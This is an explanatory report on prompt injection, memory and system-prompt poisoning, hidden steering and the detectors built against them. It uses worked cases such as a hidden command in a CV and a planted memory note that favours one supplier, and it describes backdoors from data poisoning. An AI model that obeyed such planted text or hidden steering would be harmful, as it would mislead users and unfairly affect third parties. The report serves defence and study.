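# Manipulating language models through untrusted text in prompts: injection, poisoning, hidden steering and their detection

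## How a prompt is put together and why outside text can act as an instruction

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by predicting what comes next after its prompt. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, whoever wrote it. In early chatbots, nearly all of it came from the service's developer and the user. Assistants now also read web pages, emails, uploaded files and search results, much of which strangers wrote. Untrusted text is any text in the prompt that neither the developer nor the user wrote, and it can change what the model does without the user noticing.

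The best-known form of this manipulation is prompt injection, in which text leads a model to treat material as an instruction when it should only read it. Two related forms are prompt poisoning, which corrupts material that software repeatedly loads into prompts, and hidden steering, which biases a model's answers while the task still seems to go normally. All three depend on how software assembles a prompt.

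### From separate parts to one sequence

Suppose a recruitment firm uses an assistant to sort job applications. Before the assistant scores the first application, its prompt may contain text from half a dozen sources.

| Part of the prompt | Who writes it | At the recruitment firm |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | The developer | Score each candidate against the requirements of the post |
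| Tool descriptions | The developer or the tool's supplier | One tool opens files, another sends email |
| Memory (notes saved from earlier conversations) | The assistant | This recruiter likes short summaries |
| Request | The user | Score this morning's applications |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever wrote the documents | The job advertisement, the hiring policy |
| Tool output | Whoever wrote what the tool fetches | The text of a candidate's CV |

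*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, builds up its prompt. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read mail, browse or run commands. Before the model sees anything, the software draws up a list that starts with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and the standing instructions. It then adds a message about which files the agent may change and when it must ask permission, any preferences the user has stored, and a note of the folder the agent is working in. The user's request comes last.

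The software turns this list into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and the model predicts further tokens one after another. Its output is either an answer or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the program around the model runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything through the model again. The old prompt stays unchanged at the start of the new one. According to Bolin, this cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a single turn, and the user's next message is sent with the whole history before it. Codex condenses the history only when it grows too long. A CV that the recruitment assistant opens at its second step is therefore usually still in the prompt at its tenth.

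Retrieved documents enter the prompt in much the same way. The software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the request and pastes them into the prompt. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists this as retrieval-augmented generation. Memory is simpler still, because the software just loads the saved notes as more text.

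A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running open models, says in its guide *Chat templates* that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens". A template writes the messages out one after another and puts special marker tokens between them. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its guide to the message format of its open-weight gpt-oss models. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the model writes a call to a weather tool. The tool's report (sunny, 20 degrees) is then added to the sequence under a header with the tool's name, whereas the user's message has "user" in its header. The model receives the markers as numbers in the same sequence as the text, with 200006 opening each message and 200007 closing it.

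### What the role labels do

The labels carry a ranking. When instructions conflict, OpenAI intends the gpt-oss models to put the system message first, then the developer, the user, the model's own earlier output and finally tool output. A language model has no separate code to enforce this ranking, whereas an ordinary computer's permission system checks each request and refuses those that lack authority. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, an older version of the guide, notes that models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles". A label influences the output because training has paired it with certain kinds of text and reply.

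One sign of this is that the markers for each turn are arbitrary. Hugging Face compares two chat models that share a base model but use different markers for the user's turn; either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the marker that opens the model's own turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much weight role labels have compared with the wording of the text inside them. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which label surrounded a passage. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the trace that a label leaves. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's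 own reasoning. With the correct labels, the classifier gave those passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed every label, and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's. The style of the passages was enough to produce the same internal trace as the reasoning label, and it had more effect than the label when the two conflicted.

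For agents, the most important case is text that sounds like a user but arrives as tool output. Across four open models and 200 real conversations, such text registered as 76 to 88% user and never more than 20% tool. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file it should have kept, the success rate rose from 2% where the planted request registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. The system prompt has a similar weakness. Text registered less as a system message the further into the prompt it appeared, and inserting new system labels made no difference.

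Ye and colleagues probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest commercial systems. The models they tested also did not obey everything they read. In one test, a plain command hidden in a web page succeeded in 26% of attempts on one model and in 0 to 2% on each of the others. They attribute this resistance to familiarity with known attacks. They reason that a model that resists must either register where the text came from or recognise the pattern of an attack, and the classifier results are evidence against the first explanation. If they are right, a model's resistance to familiar attacks is a poor predictor of its resistance to unfamiliar ones.

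### The hidden line in the CV

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the recruitment case to explain the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. The firm tells the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. One candidate has added a line of hidden text, for example in white letters on a white page, that tells the model to drop its earlier task and approve the candidate for interview. A recruiter who opens the file sees nothing unusual, but the software that extracts the text usually discards the colour and keeps the words.

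The sequence now contains the firm's instruction, a page about the candidate's education and past jobs, and a second instruction on the same subject as the first. The model may continue with an honest score. It may also continue with an approval, because in training, commands were so often followed by replies that carried them out. If it produces the approval, the candidate's data has acted as an instruction. The candidate did this without breaking into any system, by uploading a CV as the firm had invited him to do. The recruiter sees a favourable result that looks like all the others.

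A developer can add a sentence telling the model to disregard any commands in the CV, but that sentence is more text in the same sequence, and the model processes it along with the rest. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes an early case in which such a warning failed. Riley Goodside warned OpenAI's GPT-3 that a text for translation might contain directions meant to trick it, and GPT-3 still followed the planted direction. Later models resist such crude attacks far better, as the low success rates for plain commands indicate, but a warning still works only as well as the model has been trained to follow it.

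### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in that same post, on 12 September 2022, because the attack resembles SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites. A Twitter user had used the phrase in May, but Willison brought it into general use.

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds a command by joining fixed text, such as "find the user whose name is", to whatever a visitor types into a form. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can extend the command, and the database will run the addition even if it deletes a table. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately, so the database treats anything the visitor types as a value to look up and never runs it as part of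 the command.

Vassilev and colleagues liken prompt injection to SQL injection, since in both cases data and instructions share one channel. David C calls the comparison dangerous. He accepts that the two seem alike at first, but objects to what developers conclude from it. An SQL database carries out instructions and stores or compares values, so engineers had a real difference to enforce. A language model only predicts the next token, which gives them no such difference. He thinks it "very possible" that nothing will ever fully eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. He prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

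In 2022 Willison hoped for a prompt with separate parameters for the instruction and for blocks of data. He soon added that OpenAI already had a model with separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that it still followed commands placed in the input field. Separate fields in the interface achieve little if the model receives their contents as a single stream. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he considered parameterised prompts extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing design of language models.

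In a standard model, every token in the vocabulary has one vector, a row of numbers with which it enters the first layer. The word "approve" enters as *E*[*i*], where *E* is the table of vectors and *i* is the word's position in the vocabulary, whether it appears in the developer's instruction or in a CV. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes this design. It leaves instructions as they are but feeds in data as *R*(*E*[*i*]), where *R* is a fixed rotation that turns each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees. The surrounding software decides which tokens are data by where they came from, so an attacker cannot change how the text is labelled by wording it differently.

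Zverev and colleagues tested six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, trained on ordinary tasks without any examples of attacks. They placed a stray instruction either among the instructions or among the data, and scored how reliably each model followed it in the instructions and ignored it in the data. The rotation raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points. The average share of successful attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of commands planted in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder one. The rotation helps, but it separates instructions from data less reliably than SQL can, because the model still has to learn how to treat a label that no attacker can forge, and it learns this imperfectly.

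### Who attacks whom

The text in a prompt can come from the developer who builds the application, the user who works with it, or a third party such as the job candidate. The company that trained the model also gives it instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users among the sources of instructions and assigns each instruction a level of authority. The job candidate has no authority to instruct the recruiter's assistant.

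Vassilev and colleagues sort injections by who carries them out. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types text that overrides the developer's instructions, perhaps to extract a confidential system prompt. The victim is usually the developer. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in something the model will read, and doesn't need access to the application. The victim is often the user, who may never find out. The recruiter interviews the wrong person, and a better candidate loses a place. An assistant with access to mail could forward private messages to the attacker. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023, when companies were starting to connect chatbots to search engines and email, and demonstrated it on several systems, some built on GPT-4.

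A jailbreak differs from an indirect injection. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a user's attempt to get round restrictions on a model's output, for instance to obtain dangerous information that the model would normally refuse to give. The issue is what the model should do for anyone. In an indirect injection, the act itself may be harmless, but it is an attack because the wrong person asked for it. For example, recruiters approve candidates every day, so a filter that looks for dangerous requests would not normally block an approval. The two can overlap, since a third party may hide a jailbreak in a web page.

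Writers use the term "prompt injection" differently, which matters when comparing figures from different studies. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits it to interference by someone other than the user or the AI. Vassilev and colleagues also include direct injection, in which the user writes the attack. Willison did too at first, when the typical target was a translation service or a Twitter bot that pasted a visitor's words into its own prompt.

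### Four measures

A detector is a program or model that flags text suspected of manipulation. Its detection rate is the share of manipulated inputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Suppose the recruitment firm receives 1,000 CVs, of which 20 contain hidden commands. A detector that flags 18 of the 20 has a detection rate of 90%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 honest CVs, its false-positive rate is 5%. Even at these rates, 49 of the 67 flagged CVs, nearly three in four, come from honest applicants, and that share rises as attacks become rarer.

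Most detectors give each text a score and flag it as suspicious if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. A detection rate is therefore not very informative without the false-positive rate, since a program that flags everything detects 100% of attacks.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If a tester adds hidden text to 200 weak CVs that the model had rejected, and the model now approves 10, the rate is 5%. The rate for the model alone can be much higher than the rate for the whole system. If the firm's detector stops 18 of 20 manipulated CVs and the model follows the hidden text in one of the two that get through, the success rate is 50% for the model and 5% for the system. Even at a 5% rate, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has about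 a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

All of these rates depend on the attacker. Many tests use a fixed list of attack texts, written before the defence existed or without regard to it. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and adjusts to it. If 4 of 200 texts on a fixed list succeed, the attack success rate is 2%. If an adaptive attacker then rewrites the failed texts and succeeds in 120 of the 200 cases, the rate against the same model and defence is 60%. Ye and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which human testers and adaptive attacks reached success rates close to 100% against models with almost perfect scores on injection benchmarks.

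## How injection, poisoning and hidden steering differ

Writers on AI security disagree on what to call these attacks. For example, an attacker might plant a false document in the store that an assistant searches. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as indirect prompt injection. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it as "RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) poisoning". The security foundation OWASP's current list puts it under "Data and Model Poisoning", according to the testing company Respan (2026).

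The terms describe different aspects of an attack, so a single attack can fit all three or only one. *Prompt injection* refers to how the attack works, which is that the model obeys the text as a command. *Prompt poisoning* refers to where the text sits and how long it stays there. The corrupted item may be a system prompt, a tool description, a document store or a saved memory, and the effect lasts beyond one exchange. *Hidden steering* refers to the result, an answer or choice that favours someone without the user noticing.

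### One purchase, manipulated three ways

The manager of a bakery asks an assistant to compare three flour mills, Northfield, Osprey and Penrose, on price, quality and delivery. The assistant can search the web and keeps notes from earlier conversations. Northfield is in fact the best choice. In each version below, the assistant produces a tidy comparison with links to its sources and recommends Penrose.

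In the first version, Penrose has added a command to its product page, in white letters on a white background, for AI systems to rank Penrose first. The assistant fetches the page along with those of the other mills, the command enters the prompt as tool output, and the model follows it. This is prompt injection, and it is also hidden steering because the comparison looks like any other. It is not poisoning, because nothing remains after the conversation ends. If the manager asks again in a new conversation, the command can work only if the assistant fetches the page again.

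In the second version, the pages the assistant reads today are all clean. But three weeks ago, the manager asked it to summarise a trade article about rye prices. The article contained a command to save a note, and the assistant recorded that the bakery considers Penrose its most dependable supplier, which the manager never said. The software now loads this note with all the others, and the model takes it for the bakery's own opinion. The note is a false statement about the user and contains no command. The attack started as an injection, became poisoning when the assistant saved the note, and produced hidden steering three weeks later.

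In the third version, Penrose has paid for a buyer's guide that looks independent. The guide compares mills on the criteria where Penrose does well. It emphasizes a late delivery by Northfield four years ago and leaves out Penrose's own late deliveries. Every sentence in it may be true. The assistant finds the guide, takes it for a useful source and adopts its conclusion. This is hidden steering. It is not injection, because the guide contains no command, and it is not poisoning if the assistant reads the guide only once. If the bakery had saved the guide in a document store that the assistant searches for every purchase, the case would also be poisoning.

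Injection and poisoning can also occur without hidden steering. Vassilev and colleagues describe planted commands that make a model carry out a long task before it answers, or that forbid it to use its search tool. A user would soon notice that the assistant had become slow or useless. Poisoning can also occur without injection. An intruder who breaks into the bakery's software can rewrite the system prompt directly, and the model then follows the intruder's instructions because they are in a prompt it is supposed to follow.

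| | Prompt injection | Prompt poisoning | Hidden steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | Something the model reads for the task, such as a web page or an email | Something the software loads repeatedly, such as a memory or a system prompt | The balance of the answer, by whatever means |
| When the attacker plants it | Before or during the task | Often days or weeks before the task | At any time before the answer |
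| How long it lasts | Usually one conversation | Until someone finds and removes it | As long as its cause lasts |
| Does it contain a command? | Yes | Sometimes; a false fact or preference can be enough | Not necessarily |
| What the user could see | A stray instruction in the source, unless the attacker has made it invisible | A saved note, if the user opens the memory settings; rarely the system prompt or the tool descriptions | An answer that looks normal |
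| What a defender can inspect | The text exactly as the assistant received it | The stored item and the record of changes to it | Answers with and without the suspected source |
| In the supplier example | The white line on Penrose's page | The false note about the bakery | The buyer's guide |

How long the effect lasts is a matter of degree. In an agent such as Codex, a command read early in a long task usually stays in the prompt until the task ends. MITRE counts a malicious message in a chat thread as a form of context poisoning, because it affects the rest of the thread. When several colleagues share a channel with an agent, one person's message can change what the agent later does for the others. A chat thread is a borderline case because the effect outlasts a single exchange but ends when the user starts a new thread, whereas a false memory carries over to the new thread.

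An attack can still be an injection if its text was planted long before it takes effect. MITRE has a category for "triggered" injections, which can remain in the victim's environment until a user's action or another event activates them. A command in an email that an agent opens a month later is an injection as long as the command doesn't carry over into other tasks.

### Two meanings of "hidden"

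"Hidden" can describe text that a person cannot see or an influence that a person does not notice. The white line on Penrose's page is hidden in the first sense. MITRE lists several ways to conceal text from people, including tiny letters, letters the same colour as the background, invisible web page elements and the data attached to an image or audio file. It treats concealment as a separate technique, which an attacker can apply to a command or to ordinary content.

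Hidden steering is hidden in the second sense, meaning that the user does not notice its effect. Often only the text or only the effect is hidden. If the white line made the assistant reply with a poem about flour, the text would be invisible but its effect would be obvious. Anyone can read the buyer's guide, but the manager does not notice how it has changed the recommendation.

Much visible text also goes unread. The manager uses an assistant to avoid reading a dozen web pages, so they might miss even a command in large black letters. They might also miss a false note in the memory settings, which they could open at any time but probably never do.

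The answer can also help hide the attack. MITRE describes attacks that alter the parts of a reply people use to decide whether to trust it, such as links, suggested next steps and citations. A citation may be invented, point to the wrong document, or correctly point to material that the attacker supplied. In the bakery's case, a manager who follows the link to the buyer's guide will find that it supports the recommendation.

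A defender can find the line of white text by comparing the text a browser displays with the text the assistant extracts. This comparison won't reveal any problem with the guide, because its displayed and extracted texts are identical.

### Prompt poisoning and data poisoning

In machine learning, "poisoning" usually means data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. The corrupted data affects the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any prompt. Prompt poisoning leaves the weights unchanged, so the model would answer normally if the corrupted text were absent from the prompt.

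Suppose Penrose publishes favourable articles on hundreds of websites, and a developer collects them as training material. The developer's next model might recommend Penrose even when its prompt contains nothing about the mill. Vassilev and colleagues explain that developers are exposed to this because they gather text from a vast range of sources, and some public datasets are just lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an address on such a list after its owner has given it up and replace the page. Data poisoning can also install a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain word or phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it, because the model behaves well when that word or phrase is absent.

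The attacks also differ in how the damage can be repaired. Someone who finds a false memory can delete it, and the next conversation starts without it, but a developer who finds poisoned articles in a training set still has a model that has learned from them. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived further training, including safety training.

To help tell the two apart, the manager can ask the same question in a new conversation with memory and web search switched off. If the preference for Penrose disappears, something in the prompt probably caused it. If it remains, the likely causes are the system prompt, which the manager cannot switch off, and the weights. A preference in the weights need not come from an attack, since a mill with a lot of good press could gain the same advantage honestly.

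The distinction between injection and poisoning is less clear for document stores, because they were designed to do part of what training does. Vassilev and colleagues note that retrieval lets developers change the information a model uses without retraining it. An attacker who can add to the store can do the same. Most stores also depend on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage, which software uses to find the passages closest to a question. Corrupting the embeddings changes which passages enter the prompt, but not the weights of the model that reads them. The same text can also serve as both injection and poisoning, since an assistant may retrieve Penrose's guide today and a developer may collect it next year to train a new model.

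### How NIST, MITRE and OWASP draw the lines

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks largely by what the attacker controls, whether that is training data, the model itself, the queries sent to it, or the outside resources it reads while in use. In their glossary, "poisoning attacks" refers only to interference during training. But they list "knowledge base poisoning" as a technique of indirect prompt injection, because someone who plants a document in a store controls a resource the model reads, not its training. They cite Phantom, a method in which a single planted document served several of the attacker's aims.

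The taxonomy's glossary defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. The definition does not mention a command, so even the buyer's guide might qualify. Elsewhere, the taxonomy describes attackers who inject "malicious instructions", which would exclude the guide.

MITRE divides attacks into many small techniques, and an analyst can apply several to one incident. Prompt injection (AML.T0051) is separate from context poisoning (AML.T0080), which was added in September 2025 and covers memories and chat threads. Changing an agent's configuration, including its system prompt, and corrupting its tools are also separate techniques. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes corrupting tools as a way to keep a long-term influence over an agent, for example by altering a tool's description.

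A single attack can fall under both codes. MITRE notes that an attacker can plant memories through prompt injection, as in the second version of the bakery case. In a February 2026 report, Microsoft assigned both codes to the use of "Summarize with AI" buttons designed to plant recommendations in assistants' memories.

MITRE also comes closest to having a category for text that influences without giving a command. Its entry on "retrieval content crafting" describes content written so that users' queries will retrieve it and it will influence those users, with or without an accompanying injection. The attacker must get the content into the victim's database, so the entry fits a guide saved in the bakery's document store better than one the assistant finds on the open web. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers both injections and "false or misleading information", but it too concerns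 content placed on the victim's system.

OWASP (2026) maintains one list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. In the first list, the meaning of poisoning has widened with each edition. The 2023 entry was called "Training Data Poisoning". The 2025 entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, covers data used for two stages of training and for embeddings. According to Respan, the August 2026 edition extends poisoning to any point where a system takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data.

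The wider category of poisoning now includes cases that need very different repairs. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from the security training company HackerDNA, describes poisoning as harmful behaviour that is "baked in rather than injected at runtime" and says nobody can patch it. This description fits a model trained on bad data, but it fits a document store less well, because an administrator can often remove the false document and rebuild the index in an afternoon.

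OWASP covers attacks through memory in both its model list and its agent list. Respan reports that the model list's 2026 entry for prompt injection includes memory as a possible source of attack, and warns that one injection can persist into later sessions. The agent list, announced in December 2025, has an entry for "Memory and Context Poisoning". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises it as the corruption of document stores, memory or the prompt to plant false knowledge or bias an agent's reasoning. OWASP assigns a risk to the model list when the model is one component of an application, and to the agent list when the model acts with its own tools and memory. An assistant that searches the web and remembers its customers could fall under either, and Respan relays OWASP's advice to read both.

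The next table matches the bakery's cases, and two more kinds of prompt poisoning, to OWASP entries based on the entries' wording. Codes beginning with LLM are from OWASP's model list, and those beginning with ASI are from its agent list.

| Case | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command on a supplier's page | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection, indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Prompt Injection (LLM01), Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |
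| False note in memory | Indirect prompt injection; no separate entry for memory | Context poisoning, memory (AML.T0080.000), with prompt injection as the way in | Prompt Injection (LLM01), Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) |
| Slanted guide in the document store | Knowledge base poisoning, under indirect prompt injection | Retrieval content crafting (AML.T0066), RAG poisoning (AML.T0070) | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05), Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) |
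| Slanted guide on the open web | Depends on whether injection requires a command | No exact match among these entries | Perhaps Misinformation (LLM07) |
| Altered system prompt | No separate entry | Modified agent configuration (AML.T0081) | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) |
| Altered tool description | No separate entry | Tool poisoning (AML.T0110) | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) |

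This report places altered prompts and tools under the supply chain, following the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, which mentions compromised tools, prompts and plugins.

The buyer's guide on the open web fits OWASP's entries worst. The misinformation entry covers incomplete or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a decision, which may well describe a slanted comparison. But it also covers a model's accidental errors, so it does not identify the case as an attack. The entry for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings is similar in one respect, because Respan notes that many of these attacks succeed when the retrieved text contains no instructions. But Respan's examples mostly concern information leaking out of a store, such as when one customer's search returns another customer's documents.

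The schemes differ partly because they have different purposes. Vassilev and colleagues want a common vocabulary for researchers and standards bodies. MITRE's codes let an analyst record each step of an incident, and OWASP ranks risks so that developers know where to start. OWASP has published mappings from its 2026 model list to the NIST and MITRE schemes, which help readers find related entries, but "poisoning" still does not mean the same thing in all three.

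### "System prompt poisoning" in research papers

Poisoning can also mean corrupting the system prompt, which Guo and Cai (2025) study as a separate attack in *System Prompt Poisoning*. They argue that injection through the user's prompt compromises the answer to that input or to similar ones, whereas a poisoned system prompt can affect every later user.

They also give a formal definition. Let *s*ᵗ be the original system prompt, *s*ᵖ the poisoned one, *x* a user's prompt and *f* the model's response. An attack is system prompt poisoning if there is a set *X* of user prompts such that

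*f*(*s*ᵖ, *x*) ≠ *f*(*s*ᵗ, *x*) for every *x* in *X*.

*X* can be any size as long as it contains at least one prompt, and a larger *X* means a more general attack. For the bakery, *X* might contain only questions about flour. The assistant would then answer everything else as before, so the manager would have little reason to suspect it.

Taken literally, the formula is too broad, because it also covers a developer who changes some answers by correcting a mistake in the system prompt. The attacker's intent appears only in Guo and Cai's description of the attacker, who wants malicious output. The formula also allows only one response to each prompt. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester would have to compare how often each answer occurs.

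Guo and Cai also use "system prompt" loosely, to include "implicit" system prompts such as standing instructions mixed into the user's own message, or the first instruction in a conversation if it still applies in later turns. They would call corrupting that first instruction system prompt poisoning, while MITRE would call it thread poisoning. If the user planted the instruction to override the developer, Vassilev and colleagues would call it direct prompt injection.

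Guo and Cai describe three ways an attacker can get malicious instructions into a system prompt. The attacker can break into an application, exploit a flaw in a software library it relies on, or build an application with a malicious system prompt and distribute it to the public. In the third case the developer is the attacker, so the ranking that puts developers above users works in the attacker's favour.

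They tested their attacks on tasks from mathematics to language processing, and some of the attacks do not depend on commands. Many system prompts contain worked examples for the model to imitate. An attacker can replace these with examples that reach wrong answers, or that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In the bakery's case, the system prompt might contain earlier comparisons in which price hardly counted, and a defender who searched it for suspicious commands would find none.

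### Where each form leaves its evidence

These distinctions matter in practice once something goes wrong. Suppose the bakery signs a contract with Penrose, finds it is paying too much, and asks an investigator why the assistant recommended the mill.

If the white line was the cause, the evidence is in the tool output, so the investigator needs the text as the assistant received it that day. Opening Penrose's page in a browser will not reveal the line, and Penrose may have deleted it since. If the text the assistant read was not logged, the evidence may be gone.

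If the false note was the cause, the log of that day's web pages will show nothing malicious, and an investigator who checks only that log will miss the manipulation. The evidence is in the list of saved memories. If the software records the note's date, the investigator can use it to find the conversation about rye prices and, from there, the article. An attacker who has gained access to the account can hide this trail by editing or deleting the user's chat history, a technique MITRE describes. For a system prompt or a tool description, the corresponding evidence is a record of who changed the file and when.

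If the cause was the buyer's guide, neither the log nor the memory contains a line that can be identified as the attack. The investigator has to compare the assistant's answers with and without the guide among its sources, using many runs of each because the answers vary. If the assistant puts Penrose first in 18 of 20 runs with the guide and in 4 of 20 without it, the gap is strong evidence that the guide influenced the recommendation. It does not establish that the influence was improper, since removing an honest and informative source could change the answers just as much.

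An investigator who finds one form should still look for the others. The investigator needs to block the article as well as delete the false note from memory, because the assistant may otherwise read the article again and save the same note. Blocking the article alone would leave the existing note in place. The order of the two steps matters little.

Classification also affects incident statistics. For its 2026 model list, OWASP sorted 6,639 recorded incidents and based a quarter of the ranking on them and the rest on a vote among practitioners. Respan reports that prompt injection came first overall but would have fallen out of the top ten on incident numbers alone. The project's leaders attribute the low count to defence, since blocked attacks seldom reach public databases. Classification could also contribute, because an analyst who finds a false note in an assistant's memory may record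 it as poisoning without learning that an injection put it there.

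## The case for screening: recognising hostile text before the model acts on it

Defenders disagree about where to stop manipulated text. A developer can screen it before the model reads it, train the model to disregard planted instructions, limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds, or check prompts, tools and stored material at their source. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls a detector the easiest defence to deploy, because it needs no change to the agent or the model. It checks each tool output before the agent receives it and blocks whatever looks like an attack. The recruitment firm can add one even if it rents its model from another company and cannot retrain it. In Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*, Sahana Chennabasappa of Meta says the company's open-source screening toolkit works with "any AI system, open or closed", as long as developers can add security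 software to it.

Detectors are also quick to update, since a developer who learns of a new attack can write a rule for it the same day without changing the model. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, which describes the company's first detector, argues that a detector also makes attacks harder because they must get past both it and the model, and that less motivated attackers mostly fall back on well-known wording that is easy to catch. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, report that two detectors from the toolkit together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

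Developers decide what happens to flagged text. *RAISED* (2026) describes a set-up in which a detector scores each new tool output separately, and the software replaces any flagged output with a short notice that data has been omitted. The agent never sees the attack, but it also loses everything else in that output. If the recruitment firm did this, one suspicious line would remove a candidate's whole CV. Other systems stop the task and ask a person.

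The six kinds of detector below differ in what they examine and how long they take. In *PVDetector*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) timed four of them on one graphics card. The times for the other two, pattern matching and the model judge, come from *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

| Kind of detector | What it examines | When it flags a text | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | The wording | A phrase fits a listed pattern | Under a millisecond |
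| Trained classifier (Prompt Guard 2) | The wording | Its score passes a threshold | 0.05 seconds |
| Known-answer detection (DataSentinel) | A second model's reply to a secret test | The reply lacks the secret | 1.5 seconds |
| Attention (Attention Tracker) | Which parts of the prompt the model draws on | The model draws too little on its original instruction | 1.6 seconds |
| Internal activations (PVDetector) | The model's internal activity | The activity resembles that for a forbidden request | 0.1 seconds |
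| Model judge (in CAITLYN) | The meaning of the text | The judge model answers "malicious" | 2.1 to 2.5 seconds |

### Pattern matching

The simplest detectors search for listed phrases. Each rule is a regular expression, a template that can match, for example, "ignore" followed within a few words by "instructions". The program runs every rule over the text, returns each rule that matched with its label and severity, and blocks the text if the total severity is high enough. A person can read the rules that matched and see at once why the program blocked the text.

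In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules of an open-source detector called prompt-shield on 8,276 attacks from three collections that weren't used to design it. The rules caught 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of the attacks in the three collections. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35 to 45% of subtler ones without the usual keywords.

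Rules can do much worse than this. Liang and colleagues used 24 patterns to screen text before it reached the programming agent OpenCode. They tested this setup on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office, banking and travel tasks while some tool outputs contain planted commands. The patterns gave no protection, as the attack success rate was 16.8% without them and 17.6% with them. They raised no false alarms.

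To catch reworded attacks, Munirathinam borrowed a method biologists use to compare genes. The program lines up a text with known attacks and counts related words as near matches, so "disregard" can stand in for "ignore". On one test set, this raised the F1 score from 0.033 to 0.378. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The method also raised the false-positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on a set of harmless sentences that contain suspicious words.

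### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples instead of following a list. Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in April 2025, is a small language model of 86 million parameters that labels text "benign" or "malicious". It reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* advises developers to split longer documents into segments and scan them in parallel. Meta trained it on ordinary web text, users' requests, known attacks, synthetic injections and attacks from Meta's own tests of earlier versions. The training also penalised excessive confidence about the harmless examples, to keep the classifier from learning too narrow a category of harmless text.

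Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* is designed to label a text malicious only if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attack is harmful or likely to work. The first version had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow an instruction by accident, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". A hidden line asking AI systems to rank Penrose first might pass, since it doesn't tell the model to ignore earlier instructions.

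On a private benchmark of jailbreaks, Prompt Guard 2 detected 97.5% of attacks in English at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 21.2% for the first version. A smaller model with 22 million parameters detected 88.7% in about a fifth of the time. These figures are for attacks that users type. For planted text, Meta reports that the larger model prevented 81.2% of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, at a setting that reduced the agent's useful work by 3%. A competing classifier from ProtectAI prevented 22.2% with the same reduction.

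In their own comparison, Wang and colleagues found that Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless requests and caught every attack that combined several familiar tricks. But it missed 91 to 99% of attacks that only pretended the original task was already finished.

### Over-defence

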